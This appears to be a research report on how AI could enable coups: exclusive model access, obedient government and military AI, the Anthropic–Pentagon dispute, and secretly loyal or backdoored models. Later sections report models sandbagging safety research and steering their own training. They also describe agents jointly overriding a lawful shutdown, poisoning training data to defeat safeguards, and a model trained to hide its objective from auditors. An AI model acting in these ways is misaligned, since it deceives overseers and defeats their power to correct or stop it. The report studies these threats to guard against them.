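| California, SB 53 | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; safety incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" use; no underlying test data; no independent check |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; registration of the developer | The same gaps, and no protection for whistleblowers |
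| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level safety framework; serious incidents | Detailed reports only for models on the market; developers judge which changes are material |

In California, developers must send the summaries to Cal OES, a state office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Three months is a long time in a fast takeoff. Regulators can sometimes demand more detail, but only about systems they know exist.

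These rules mostly address accidents and AI systems that evade their developer's control. Kwon and Casper list no duty to report who can use the strongest model, which is what a regulator worried about coups would most want to know. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and what restrictions apply to each tier. These disclosures would give competitors little help, but they would be easy to falsify if only the people with access knew the truth. California protects employees who report risks, but this safeguard too weakens as AI replaces employees.

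### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company warned that such capabilities would soon spread (quoted in Willison, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

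Anthropic, a private company, held a coup-enabling capability that almost nobody else had, and it chose about 50 organisations to share it with. Everyone else, including most governments, had to wait. The choice looks sensible as a security measure, but no law specified which organisations Anthropic had to include.

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release came only nine weeks after the announcement, but the same delay would be much more worrying in a fast takeoff.

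Anthropic has kept two tiers of access since then. Its current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference in their scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one test of scientific research, the difference is less than a percentage point. The public therefore seems to get about the same help as vetted organisations do with strategy and most other intellectual work, while Anthropic restricts help with hacking and biology. A coup plotter with Mythos would have an advantage in cyber offence but probably little in political planning.

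Glasswing also gave the restricted model to dozens of organisations, some of them competitors, which had good reason to object if Anthropic used it against them. This is quite different from one executive having sole control. A bigger concern would be how many people at Anthropic could use the model without safeguards or monitoring, and that number isn't public.

### The government as gatekeeper

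On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

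Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the rival models, so others can easily check the claim. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

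Observers disagreed about the motive for the order. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over the terms for military use of its models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had provoked it by advertising how dangerous its model was. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

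Whatever the motive, officials had removed a model from hundreds of millions of users within hours, without a new law. The order applied to foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could still legally use the models internally. In general, blocking a release widens the gap between the people who already have the model, who keep it, and everyone else. An official who wanted exclusive access could start with a very similar order. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone had that aim in June, and the controls lasted less than three weeks.

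Meanwhile, the government was arranging earlier access for itself. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which developers give the government their models up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Just Security notes. But on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the federal government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

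Giving the government early access to new models could make a coup by a company less likely, because somebody outside the company would know what its newest model could do. Anthropic has promised the government's evaluators early access to relevant models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them and a large allocation of computing power. But the risk of a coup by a head of state could grow if this arrangement also let political leaders use a model that the legislature, the courts and the public didn't have. That risk depends largely on which officials get access, whether they may do anything other than test the model, and whether their version refuses harmful requests. The Center for American Progress noted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish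 it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it restricts officials in these ways. The framework also covers models that a company plans to release, whereas the coup scenarios mostly involve models that a company keeps to itself.

### Who has the strongest cyber capabilities now

Anthropic is no longer the only company with a model built for cybersecurity work. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rival with a capable model makes it harder for anyone at Anthropic to keep such capabilities to themselves.

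Safeguards seem to matter about as much as which model someone has. With its safeguards off, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same test, higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for a small set of vetted organisations. So an insider with permission to switch off the safeguards on a less restricted model might get far more help with hacking than the public does, even without access to a secret model.

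Anthropic chose to publish these scores. A developer hiding its capabilities, as Davidson and colleagues fear, would leave its best model out of the comparison, so the gap between insiders and everyone else could be larger than the scores suggest.

A coup would also take much more than the ability to score highly on a hacking test. Someone who broke into a defence ministry's network would still face soldiers, unless the armed forces had come to rely on machines that an intruder could command.

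### Open questions about exclusive access

Much of the research on this mechanism starts with measurement. Charnock and colleagues suggest tracking the share of a developer's internal inference compute that goes to internally deployed models, and how those models score on tests of AI research, with new scores at each major update or every 90 days. These figures could show whether the gap between insiders and the public is growing, but not how large a gap is dangerous. To judge that, researchers would need to work out, mostly from evidence other than benchmark scores, which capabilities a small group must have to itself to carry out a coup, how far ahead of its opponents it must be, and for how long.

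Monitoring powerful insiders is also a technical problem. A company can log every request to its helpful-only models, but the logs are of little use if the chief executive can switch them off or delete them. Davidson and colleagues want security that is robust even against senior executives. Someone would have to design it so that no single person controlled all access and researchers could still do their work.

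The hardest question may be when to restrict access to a dangerous model. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have made exclusive access impossible, but it would also have given criminals a tool for attacking hospitals and banks before anyone had fixed the software flaws it could exploit. Giving several independent institutions access without a public release might avoid both problems, but only if at least one of them could recognise a coup plot and had enough power of its own to resist it.

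## Government agencies and armed forces run by obedient AI

Giving several institutions good AI protects a country from a coup only if those institutions are willing to resist one. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders will use AI with *singular loyalty*, meaning open obedience to one person or a small group, to replace the people who would resist. Officials could write this obedience into a contract and defend it publicly.

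### Why leaders would want singular loyalty and might get it

Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. Systems for the army and the civil service will probably attract a lot of scrutiny, and many people will want them to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems. A president who wants policies carried out quickly would like a workforce that never argues, even without planning to stay in office illegally. The president can also reasonably argue for obedience, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. The main reason for a leader to hesitate is that the next president would inherit the same systems.

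Leaders might also get obedient systems because nobody can agree on a better rule. People want AI to follow the law, its instructions, its institution's norms and ordinary morality, and these often conflict. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the army to close the legislature. The government's lawyers call the order legal, and a few hours later a court rules that it isn't. A human colonel can stall for a day, phone other officers and watch the news. An AI system needs a rule for what to do until the dispute is settled. If it stops whenever anyone disputes an order's legality, an opponent could delay a genuine defence of the country by going to court. If it accepts the word of the government's lawyers, requiring it to obey the law does little to protect against the government.

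An AI system may also have much less information than a colonel would, and whoever controls that information could give it a false account of recent events. Davidson and colleagues note that existing military AI simply follows instructions, while human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Without those operators, someone has to design the system to keep its own use legal, and commanders may not trust its judgment when it refuses an order they insist is lawful.

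In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, officials buy combat robots while a rival power is threatening the country. The officials train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. Nobody is planning a coup, but the robots turn out to obey some illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues think an army is more likely to end up with systems like these than to deploy systems deliberately trained for coups.

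A plotter might not know whether the army's AI would help with a coup. Asking human officers is dangerous because any of them could report the conversation. But a leader with private copies of the AI could test how it responds to such orders thousands of times, and could use a more capable AI adviser to look for legal arguments that the copies accept. This would remove much of the uncertainty that deters plotters today, so it matters who can run test copies of military models.

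Scrutiny tends to weaken in a crisis. War, or the threat of it, could lead an army to deploy weapons that nobody has properly tested. A pandemic or natural disaster could give a head of state emergency powers to put AI into government offices with little involvement from the legislature. A fast takeoff could create the same urgency in peacetime, since a few months' delay might leave a country's weapons years behind a rival's.

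### Backsliding without a robot army

A leader could make much progress towards an executive coup using only software. Most governments have more legal powers than they have staff to use. Suppose a tax agency may audit anyone but has only enough inspectors to check one return in a hundred. With AI inspectors, it could audit every donor to the opposition, and each audit would be legal and might find a real violation. Staffing also limits surveillance, because people have to read the messages and follow up the leads. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to make both selective enforcement and wide surveillance much easier.

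A leader who wants to draw up a list of opposition donors and act on it now needs many officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or keep a copy of the list. One person with loyal AI could do it alone. Losing such officials would be most serious in bodies that exist to check the executive. Davidson and colleagues give electoral commissions as an example.

They also sketch how the process might begin. A popular president announces that AI will be used throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. The media protest and some officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. The resignations, which would normally slow the government down, create vacancies that AI can fill.

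Two other changes could make voters and workers less able to object. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens, and a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could be less accountable for the same reason. AI might also cause mass unemployment and bitter new political disputes, and researchers have linked such upheaval to both coups and democratic backsliding.

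If the leader also had exclusive access to the strongest AI, it could help plan the campaign. In the most extreme scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections and prosecute opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually nobody is left who can stop the leader from dissolving the legislature. This scenario needs much more capable AI than the tax example, and it assumes that superhuman persuasion and strategy would work well in real elections. Davidson and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large an advantage AI would have there. Adding a million strategists is less clearly useful for winning an election than adding researchers is for developing a weapon.

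The basic version, with loyal AI clerks and investigators, needs the least advanced technology and doesn't require a fast takeoff. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a paper on how governments could lose control of automated infrastructure, also think consolidation by an incumbent is probably more plausible than a classic coup. But backsliding is slow, which leaves time for elections and lawsuits. AI systems can also record every instruction they receive. A full log of a president's orders would be better evidence than most bureaucracies produce, if a court or legislature could obtain it.

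### Four ways to gain military force

Davidson and colleagues describe four routes to a coup using military AI. Three require the state to have deployed fully autonomous weapons widely, though not throughout its forces. The points of failure in the table below are inferences from their account.

| Route | Precondition | Human check removed | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Deployed weapons put one leader's orders first | Soldiers who refuse | Lawyers, officers or legislators reject the design before deployment |
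| Secret loyalties | The army has bought weapons that secretly serve an outsider | The whole chain of command | An independent auditor or a rival developer's AI finds the loyalty |
| Hacking | Many weapons have exploitable flaws, and the attacker has far better cyber capabilities than the defenders | The need to win over each unit | Units that the attacker missed fight back |
| Secret build-up | One group has both AI that can design weapons and factories that run without people | Workers who would notice and report it | The project needs land, power and materials on a visible scale |

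**A flawed command structure** helps someone who already has authority, such as a president or a senior general. Because the loyalty is open, many people can object before the weapons enter service, but they may struggle to win the argument. "The robots obey the commander-in-chief" sounds like how armies are meant to work, and Davidson and colleagues expect officials to find it easy to dismiss coup warnings as speculative.

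**Secret loyalties** in military AI could give control of an army to someone with no military position, such as an AI executive. The main difficulty for the army is that even careful checks when it buys weapons could come too late if the AI that designed them was already compromised.

**Hacking** is harder when the attacker has to break into several different systems. Suppose an army has ten types of autonomous weapon, and an attacker needs to control five of them. If all ten run the same software and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking it, the plot has a 10% chance of success. If each type runs separate software and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each one, the chance of breaking at least five is about 0.16%. Variety therefore protects very well against a moderately capable attacker.

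Now suppose the attacker has a 50% chance against each type. The plot succeeds 50% of the time with shared software and 62% of the time with separate software, so variety makes things slightly worse. The example favours the defenders by assuming that the attempts are independent, since an attacker who breaks one system often learns something about the others. An army's main protection against hackers may therefore fail in the case that worries takeoff researchers most, where one group has an overwhelming lead in cyber offence. Such an attacker might not need to control the weapons, because disabling the forces that would have defended the government could be enough.

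**A secret build-up** could happen even if the state has no autonomous weapons. A head of state could misuse procurement rules to assemble a personal guard. A company could build a large civilian industry of factories and general-purpose robots, then convert it to military production if the government tried to break the company up. Davidson and colleagues find this more plausible than a chief executive building a secret army from the start, and note that antitrust cases often take years, which could be far too slow. This route depends more on a fast takeoff than the others do, because one group has to get far ahead of every existing army in weapons design. It also needs cheap robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1.

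AI could also help with a coup by human soldiers, who, according to Singh, mostly want to join the winning side. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers nearly all rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as capturing a radio station, except that each officer would hear the news from a trusted source. Sahoo and Shenk cite Turkey's failed coup of 2016 as a case where the government kept channels it could use to dispute the plotters' claim that they were bound to win. Officers who rely on an AI adviser would need a similar channel that is independent of it.

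### Coup-proofing and the problem of shared dependence

Rulers have long tried to arrange their armed forces so that nobody can use them for a coup. Political scientists call this *coup-proofing*. James Quinlivan's 1999 article "Coup-Proofing" examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, kept separate armed forces alongside the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the army and each other.

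De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* is about *counterbalancing*, the division of armed power among forces that can check one another. De Bruin finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. But creating a new force can provoke an attempt, because regular officers see it as a threat to their position. If an army announced plans to replace its officers with machines, they might have a similar reason to attempt a coup before the machines arrived.

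Counterbalancing protects whoever is in power, including a dictator, and a new guard loyal to the president could make an executive coup easier. Counterbalancing also relies on differences between the forces, which human forces get from having separate commanders, careers and loyalties. Two robot forces running copies of the same model might have none of these differences, even if the state gave them separate uniforms and headquarters.

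Sahoo and Shenk study a related problem in computing, *compute-sovereignty capture*, in which a civilian authority keeps its legal powers over important computer systems, and may own the hardware, but can't put decisions such as a shutdown into effect and has no independent way to restore control. They think the computing equivalent of counterbalancing is useful only if no single coalition can disable every recovery path.

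Here is a small example. Suppose a government has three ways to halt its autonomous weapons:

| Way to halt the weapons | Parties that have to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Order from the general staff | General staff, supplier A |
| Off-switch at an independent inspectorate | Inspectorate, supplier B |
| Court order | Court, supplier A |

A coalition needs at least one party from each row to disable all three. No party appears in every row, so none can do it alone. The smallest coalitions that could do it are supplier A with supplier B, and supplier A with the inspectorate.

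Suppose all three methods check people's identities through the same login service. Whoever controls that service can block all three alone, and adding a fourth or fifth method that uses it would make no difference. The result is the same if supplier B built its product on supplier A's model. In both cases, the government would still appear to have three independent safeguards on an organisation chart.

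In Sahoo and Shenk's example, five AI agents handle planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and restarting interrupted services. A civilian authority has ordered a dangerous AI workload to stop. No agent can undo the order alone, but the scheduling and restart agents can together. The scheduling agent classifies the workload as critical and creates a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and the restart agent then starts the copy. The planning, cyber defence and restart agents can also undo the order together, because the cyber defence agent can flag the issuing official as suspicious, which cancels the order.

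Five agents can form 31 coalitions, and 10 of them can defeat the stop. Eight of those contain both the scheduling agent and the restart agent, and two contain the other dangerous combination without the scheduling agent. Each action follows the rules, so an inspector who tested the agents one at a time from normal conditions would find nothing wrong.

The same thing happens with emergency powers. The agents' freedom of action comes from four emergency measures, each approved by a different office. No single measure is dangerous, but two of the six possible pairs are, and so is every set of three or more. In a crisis, each office could therefore review its own measure carefully and still miss a dangerous combination.

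Noticing the restart and repeating the stop order doesn't solve the problem either, because the restart agent can act again. The government has to remove the agent's power to restart things or make the stop order impossible for any agent to override. Either remedy can also block legitimate services from recovering after a failure.

Sahoo and Shenk worked out their results by hand for one invented system. They ran no experiment and make no claim about political outcomes. They stress that control of computers is not itself a coup, because a coup would still need officials to comply and some organisation to apply force. Their model assumes that the stop order is lawful. If a president gives the order to disarm the forces that defend the legislature, the fact that nobody can override it makes a coup easier. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that their safeguards could strengthen an incumbent's hold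 on power.

### How far armed forces have automated

No army has come close to replacing its soldiers with machines. The US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) has used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude assists people, who can still refuse. The US Air Force is also developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, was still explaining how simulations and exercises could help operators trust the drones.

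US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 that took effect in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The directive deals mainly with accidents and unlawful attacks. A weapon could fully comply with it and still be controlled by a single commander, provided that the commander exercised the required judgment.

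There are good reasons to doubt that the military routes to a coup will open soon. Armies automate piecemeal, and a combat robot that relies on human crews for transport, repairs and ammunition still depends on human consent. The American services buy much of their equipment separately and are often rivals, so one flawed command structure would probably cover only part of the country's forces. Major weapons programmes often take a decade or more, so if AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them in a year, most of the army's hardware will not have changed in that time.

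Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup may need only a few battalions, as long as the other forces don't intervene. Partial automation could then be enough, because machines that act immediately might convince human officers that the coup was going to succeed. Repairs and ammunition matter less in the first days, when coups are usually decided, than in the months that follow. By then, a regime with a loyal AI civil service might need much less cooperation than earlier juntas did.

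The point about slow procurement is harder to answer. Davidson and colleagues expect AI researchers to advance military technology so quickly that governments will feel forced to deploy it, but new designs still have to be manufactured. Faster research makes the first three routes more likely only if factories speed up too, or if armies can turn existing equipment into autonomous weapons with new software. Otherwise, a takeoff mainly in software would leave perhaps several years in which AI was extremely capable but humans still controlled most military force. During that period, AI-assisted backsliding and AI-assisted coups by human soldiers look like the more serious threats.

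### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company that supplies AI to an army can write limits on its use into the contract. Davidson and colleagues recommend this partly because a government can't change such terms on its own. But in 2026 the US government showed that it could punish a company for keeping those limits.

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. This chronology comes from an appeals court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

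On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the contractor ban seemed to conflict with another part of the announcement, which said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six more months. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts have ruled on the matter, and they disagree.

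In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, along with the ban on federal use and the order to contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the official record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

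So the department can keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

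NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, which leaves the question of who decides. The government argued in May that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The judges in the majority took this seriously and wrote that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. Thayer (2026), who supports the department from outside government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that companies may turn down its business, but an army can't base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

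Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also argued, in its request for a rehearing, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Both sides have legitimate concerns when it comes to preventing coups. A company that could disable a country's armed forces at a critical moment would have a dangerous amount of power over the government. But if a contract permits any lawful use, the executive in practice decides what is lawful until a court intervenes, which could be too late in a coup. A ban on domestic surveillance gives the supplier grounds to object earlier, while others still have time to react. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of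 dollars in lost business, which may discourage other suppliers from objecting.

At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted. Both judges took these concerns as support for letting the department drop Claude, but they are at least as good a reason to be slow to give any company's model command of weapons.

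### Proposed rules for military command

Davidson and colleagues' central rule is that no one person should be able to direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could follow this rule by keeping its existing hierarchy and putting each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. A general who wanted a large force would then need the cooperation of many human subordinates, any of whom could refuse. This preserves much of the current protection against coups, but it gives up some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

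The alternative is to let a large force act as one, but only on orders that several people approve, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and possibly a judicial veto. Requiring more approvals makes the force harder to misuse but easier to paralyse. If any three of five officers can authorise an order, a plotter has to win over three of them, and an enemy has to kill or cut off three to stop the force from acting. If four must approve, the plotter has to win over four, but the enemy has to remove only two. An army that fears a foreign attack will prefer a lower threshold than one that fears its own generals.

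Several other rules deal with compromised machines:

- **Several suppliers:** no single supplier should provide so many weapons that it could carry out a coup by subverting them. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers, or one developer could compromise them all.
- **Off-switches:** people should be able to shut the weapons down remotely through a simple mechanism that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. A plotter who captured the switch could disarm loyal forces, so control of it has to be divided too.
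- **No domestic use:** autonomous weapons might be barred from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving any human insurrection to human soldiers. Davidson and colleagues consider this more speculative. Robots that surround a parliament may never have to fire.
- **Oversight of production:** both the executive and the legislature should supervise research on powerful new weapons, along with any factory that could quickly switch to making them.

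They also want military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and many independent groups to test it in a wide range of scenarios before deployment.

The rule about suppliers may be the hardest to keep in a fast takeoff. Only three companies have led the AI frontier in recent years, and the US military has just excluded one of them. If one of the other two pulled far ahead, a defence ministry would have to choose between the best available weapons and a second supplier whose inferior weapons might lose it a war. Sahoo and Shenk observe that officials can impose safeguards most easily when they sign a contract. That is a reason to settle the rule while several developers still have comparable systems to sell.

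## AI systems with secret loyalties

Lawyers, officers and legislators can see singular loyalty and object to it, but nobody can object to a secret loyalty, because the AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it.

In their ICML paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. They call this actor, which could be a state, a company or one person, the *principal*. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Davidson and colleagues worry about executives and also about foreign powers, which they expect to have some insiders in each other's top AI projects.

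### How broad a loyalty can be

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the model acts on its loyalty. A narrowly activated model acts only when it receives a specific signal, such as a password, while a broadly activated one treats every interaction as a possible chance to help the principal. *Action breadth* is how much freedom the model has once it acts, from doing one thing the attacker fixed in advance to using its own judgment about what would help most.

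In these invented examples, the principal is always the chief executive of the company that built the model:

| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **One specific signal** | When a code word appears, the model adds a sentence praising the executive | When the code word appears, the model spends the rest of the session helping the executive however it can |
| **The model judges the situation** | Whenever a user seems to be investigating the company, the model leaves out the same damaging fact | The model runs a government office competently for years, and tilts advice and appointments towards the executive when it expects nobody to notice |

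Systems in the bottom right corner are the most worrying for coups. A plotter cannot list in advance every order, inspection and appointment that will matter over several years, so would want a system that can work this out for itself. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for systems that pursue their principal's interests reliably and flexibly, excluding models with just a few abnormal behaviours chosen beforehand. Kwon and colleagues use a wider definition. Most experiments so far concern the top left corner, so some of the evidence for "secret loyalties" in this newer sense is not evidence for the threat the 2025 coup report described.

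Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, rank similar threats by sophistication. They think political bias is the least concerning, because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. *Backdoors*, in which a particular trigger sets off malicious behaviour, come next and are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, which let users get around the model's safeguards. The most sophisticated threats are loyalties that involve scheming on an attacker's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but might acquire them soon.

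### Backdoors and accidental scheming

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behavior it causes, and a defender can look for the link between them. A model with a broad loyalty may have no such link, because it could help its principal once and later pass up a similar opportunity that it judged too risky.

A broadly loyal model has to know who its principal is and give that person's interests special weight. Kwon and colleagues suggest looking for this inside the model, by comparing how it treats a suspected principal with how it treats similar people. But any model trained on the internet knows a lot about famous executives, so an investigator would have to distinguish knowledge of a person from loyalty to them.

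Secret loyalty also resembles *scheming*, in which an AI system hides its aims from its supervisors so that it can achieve them. Researchers have mostly worried about scheming that arises accidentally in training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) lists recent "sparks of scheming", including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs found no typical malicious schemer behind these cases, and nobody had planted the behaviour for a principal's benefit. But the cases do suggest that models are getting closer to the abilities that Banerjee and Aarne thought were missing.

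The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a hidden goal from its content. An intentional goal comes from an adversary who, unlike a training process, can find out how the defenders' tests work and prepare for them. But an adversary may be deterred by the threat of prison. They also have to give the model a very specific goal and be confident that it is there, which will be hard if alignment turns out to be hard.

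A secretly loyal AI system has a human ally. A system that wanted something no human wants would have to acquire money and influence from people who would oppose it if they understood its aims, while one loyal to a chief executive can suggest ways to use the executive's existing money and authority. The loyalty also limits what the system would want to do, since the executive presumably wants to stay alive and keep family and friends alive. A secretly loyal AI therefore has much less reason to kill everyone than an AI scheming toward arbitrary goals, but it may find it easier to take over a government.

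The attacker and the defenders can both lose if systems that seem loyal turn out to have some other goal. Finnveden, Davidson's co-author, has concluded that preventing secret loyalties could also make an AI takeover less likely, because fewer people would hand power to such systems. The essay is less hopeful, since many attackers might accept a 90% chance of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

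### From one model generation to the next

Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work would take a lot of technical labour. Automated research removes that obstacle, because an executive with exclusive access to AI systems that are capable researchers could have them do the work. There might also be few human developers left to notice.

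An AI system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models, because developers already use their models to build the next ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess how well aligned new models are. If a secretly loyal model did all of this, it could give its successor the same loyalty and help certify the successor as safe. The successor could do the same for the model after it. Eventually the company might sell a later model with the same loyalty to an army or a ministry that had never used the original.

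Davidson and colleagues expect the first step to be the hardest, because other models in the company might detect the attempt and oppose it. Once loyal systems work throughout the development process, they would help with later attempts. These systems need not be copies of each other, because the same loyal AI researchers might have designed a wide variety of AI systems for the company.

Some evidence suggests that models can pass on traits without people noticing. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on research in which models picked up violent tendencies from other models' training data, although the data contained no references to violence. The researchers could not explain why. Inheriting a tendency is very different from inheriting a plan to help a particular person take power, and whether models could inherit such a plan in the same way is an open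 question.

Each new generation of models gives auditors another chance to catch a secret loyalty. Suppose each audit has a 40% chance of catching it. If the audits of five successive generations are independent, the loyalty gets past all of them with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%. But if the first audit misses it because the method can't detect that kind of loyalty, the next four will probably miss it too, and the probability of getting past all five could stay close to 60%. If the loyal model helps to design the later audits, they could be even less likely to catch it.

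A fast takeoff would also leave less time between audits. If a developer produces a new generation every six months, a ninefold speed-up would shorten that interval to about three weeks. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson expects attacks of this kind to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, which is also when a fast takeoff would begin.

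### What auditors have been able to find

An *alignment audit* is an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. The best-known test of such audits is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to get high scores from *reward models*, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, even where this conflicted with what people wanted. They taught it 52 made-up biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to hide its objective when people asked about it.

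Four teams, none of which knew the objective, investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. It failed, despite extensive efforts. (Davidson and colleagues write that "all four teams" with access to the training data succeeded, which is one too many.)

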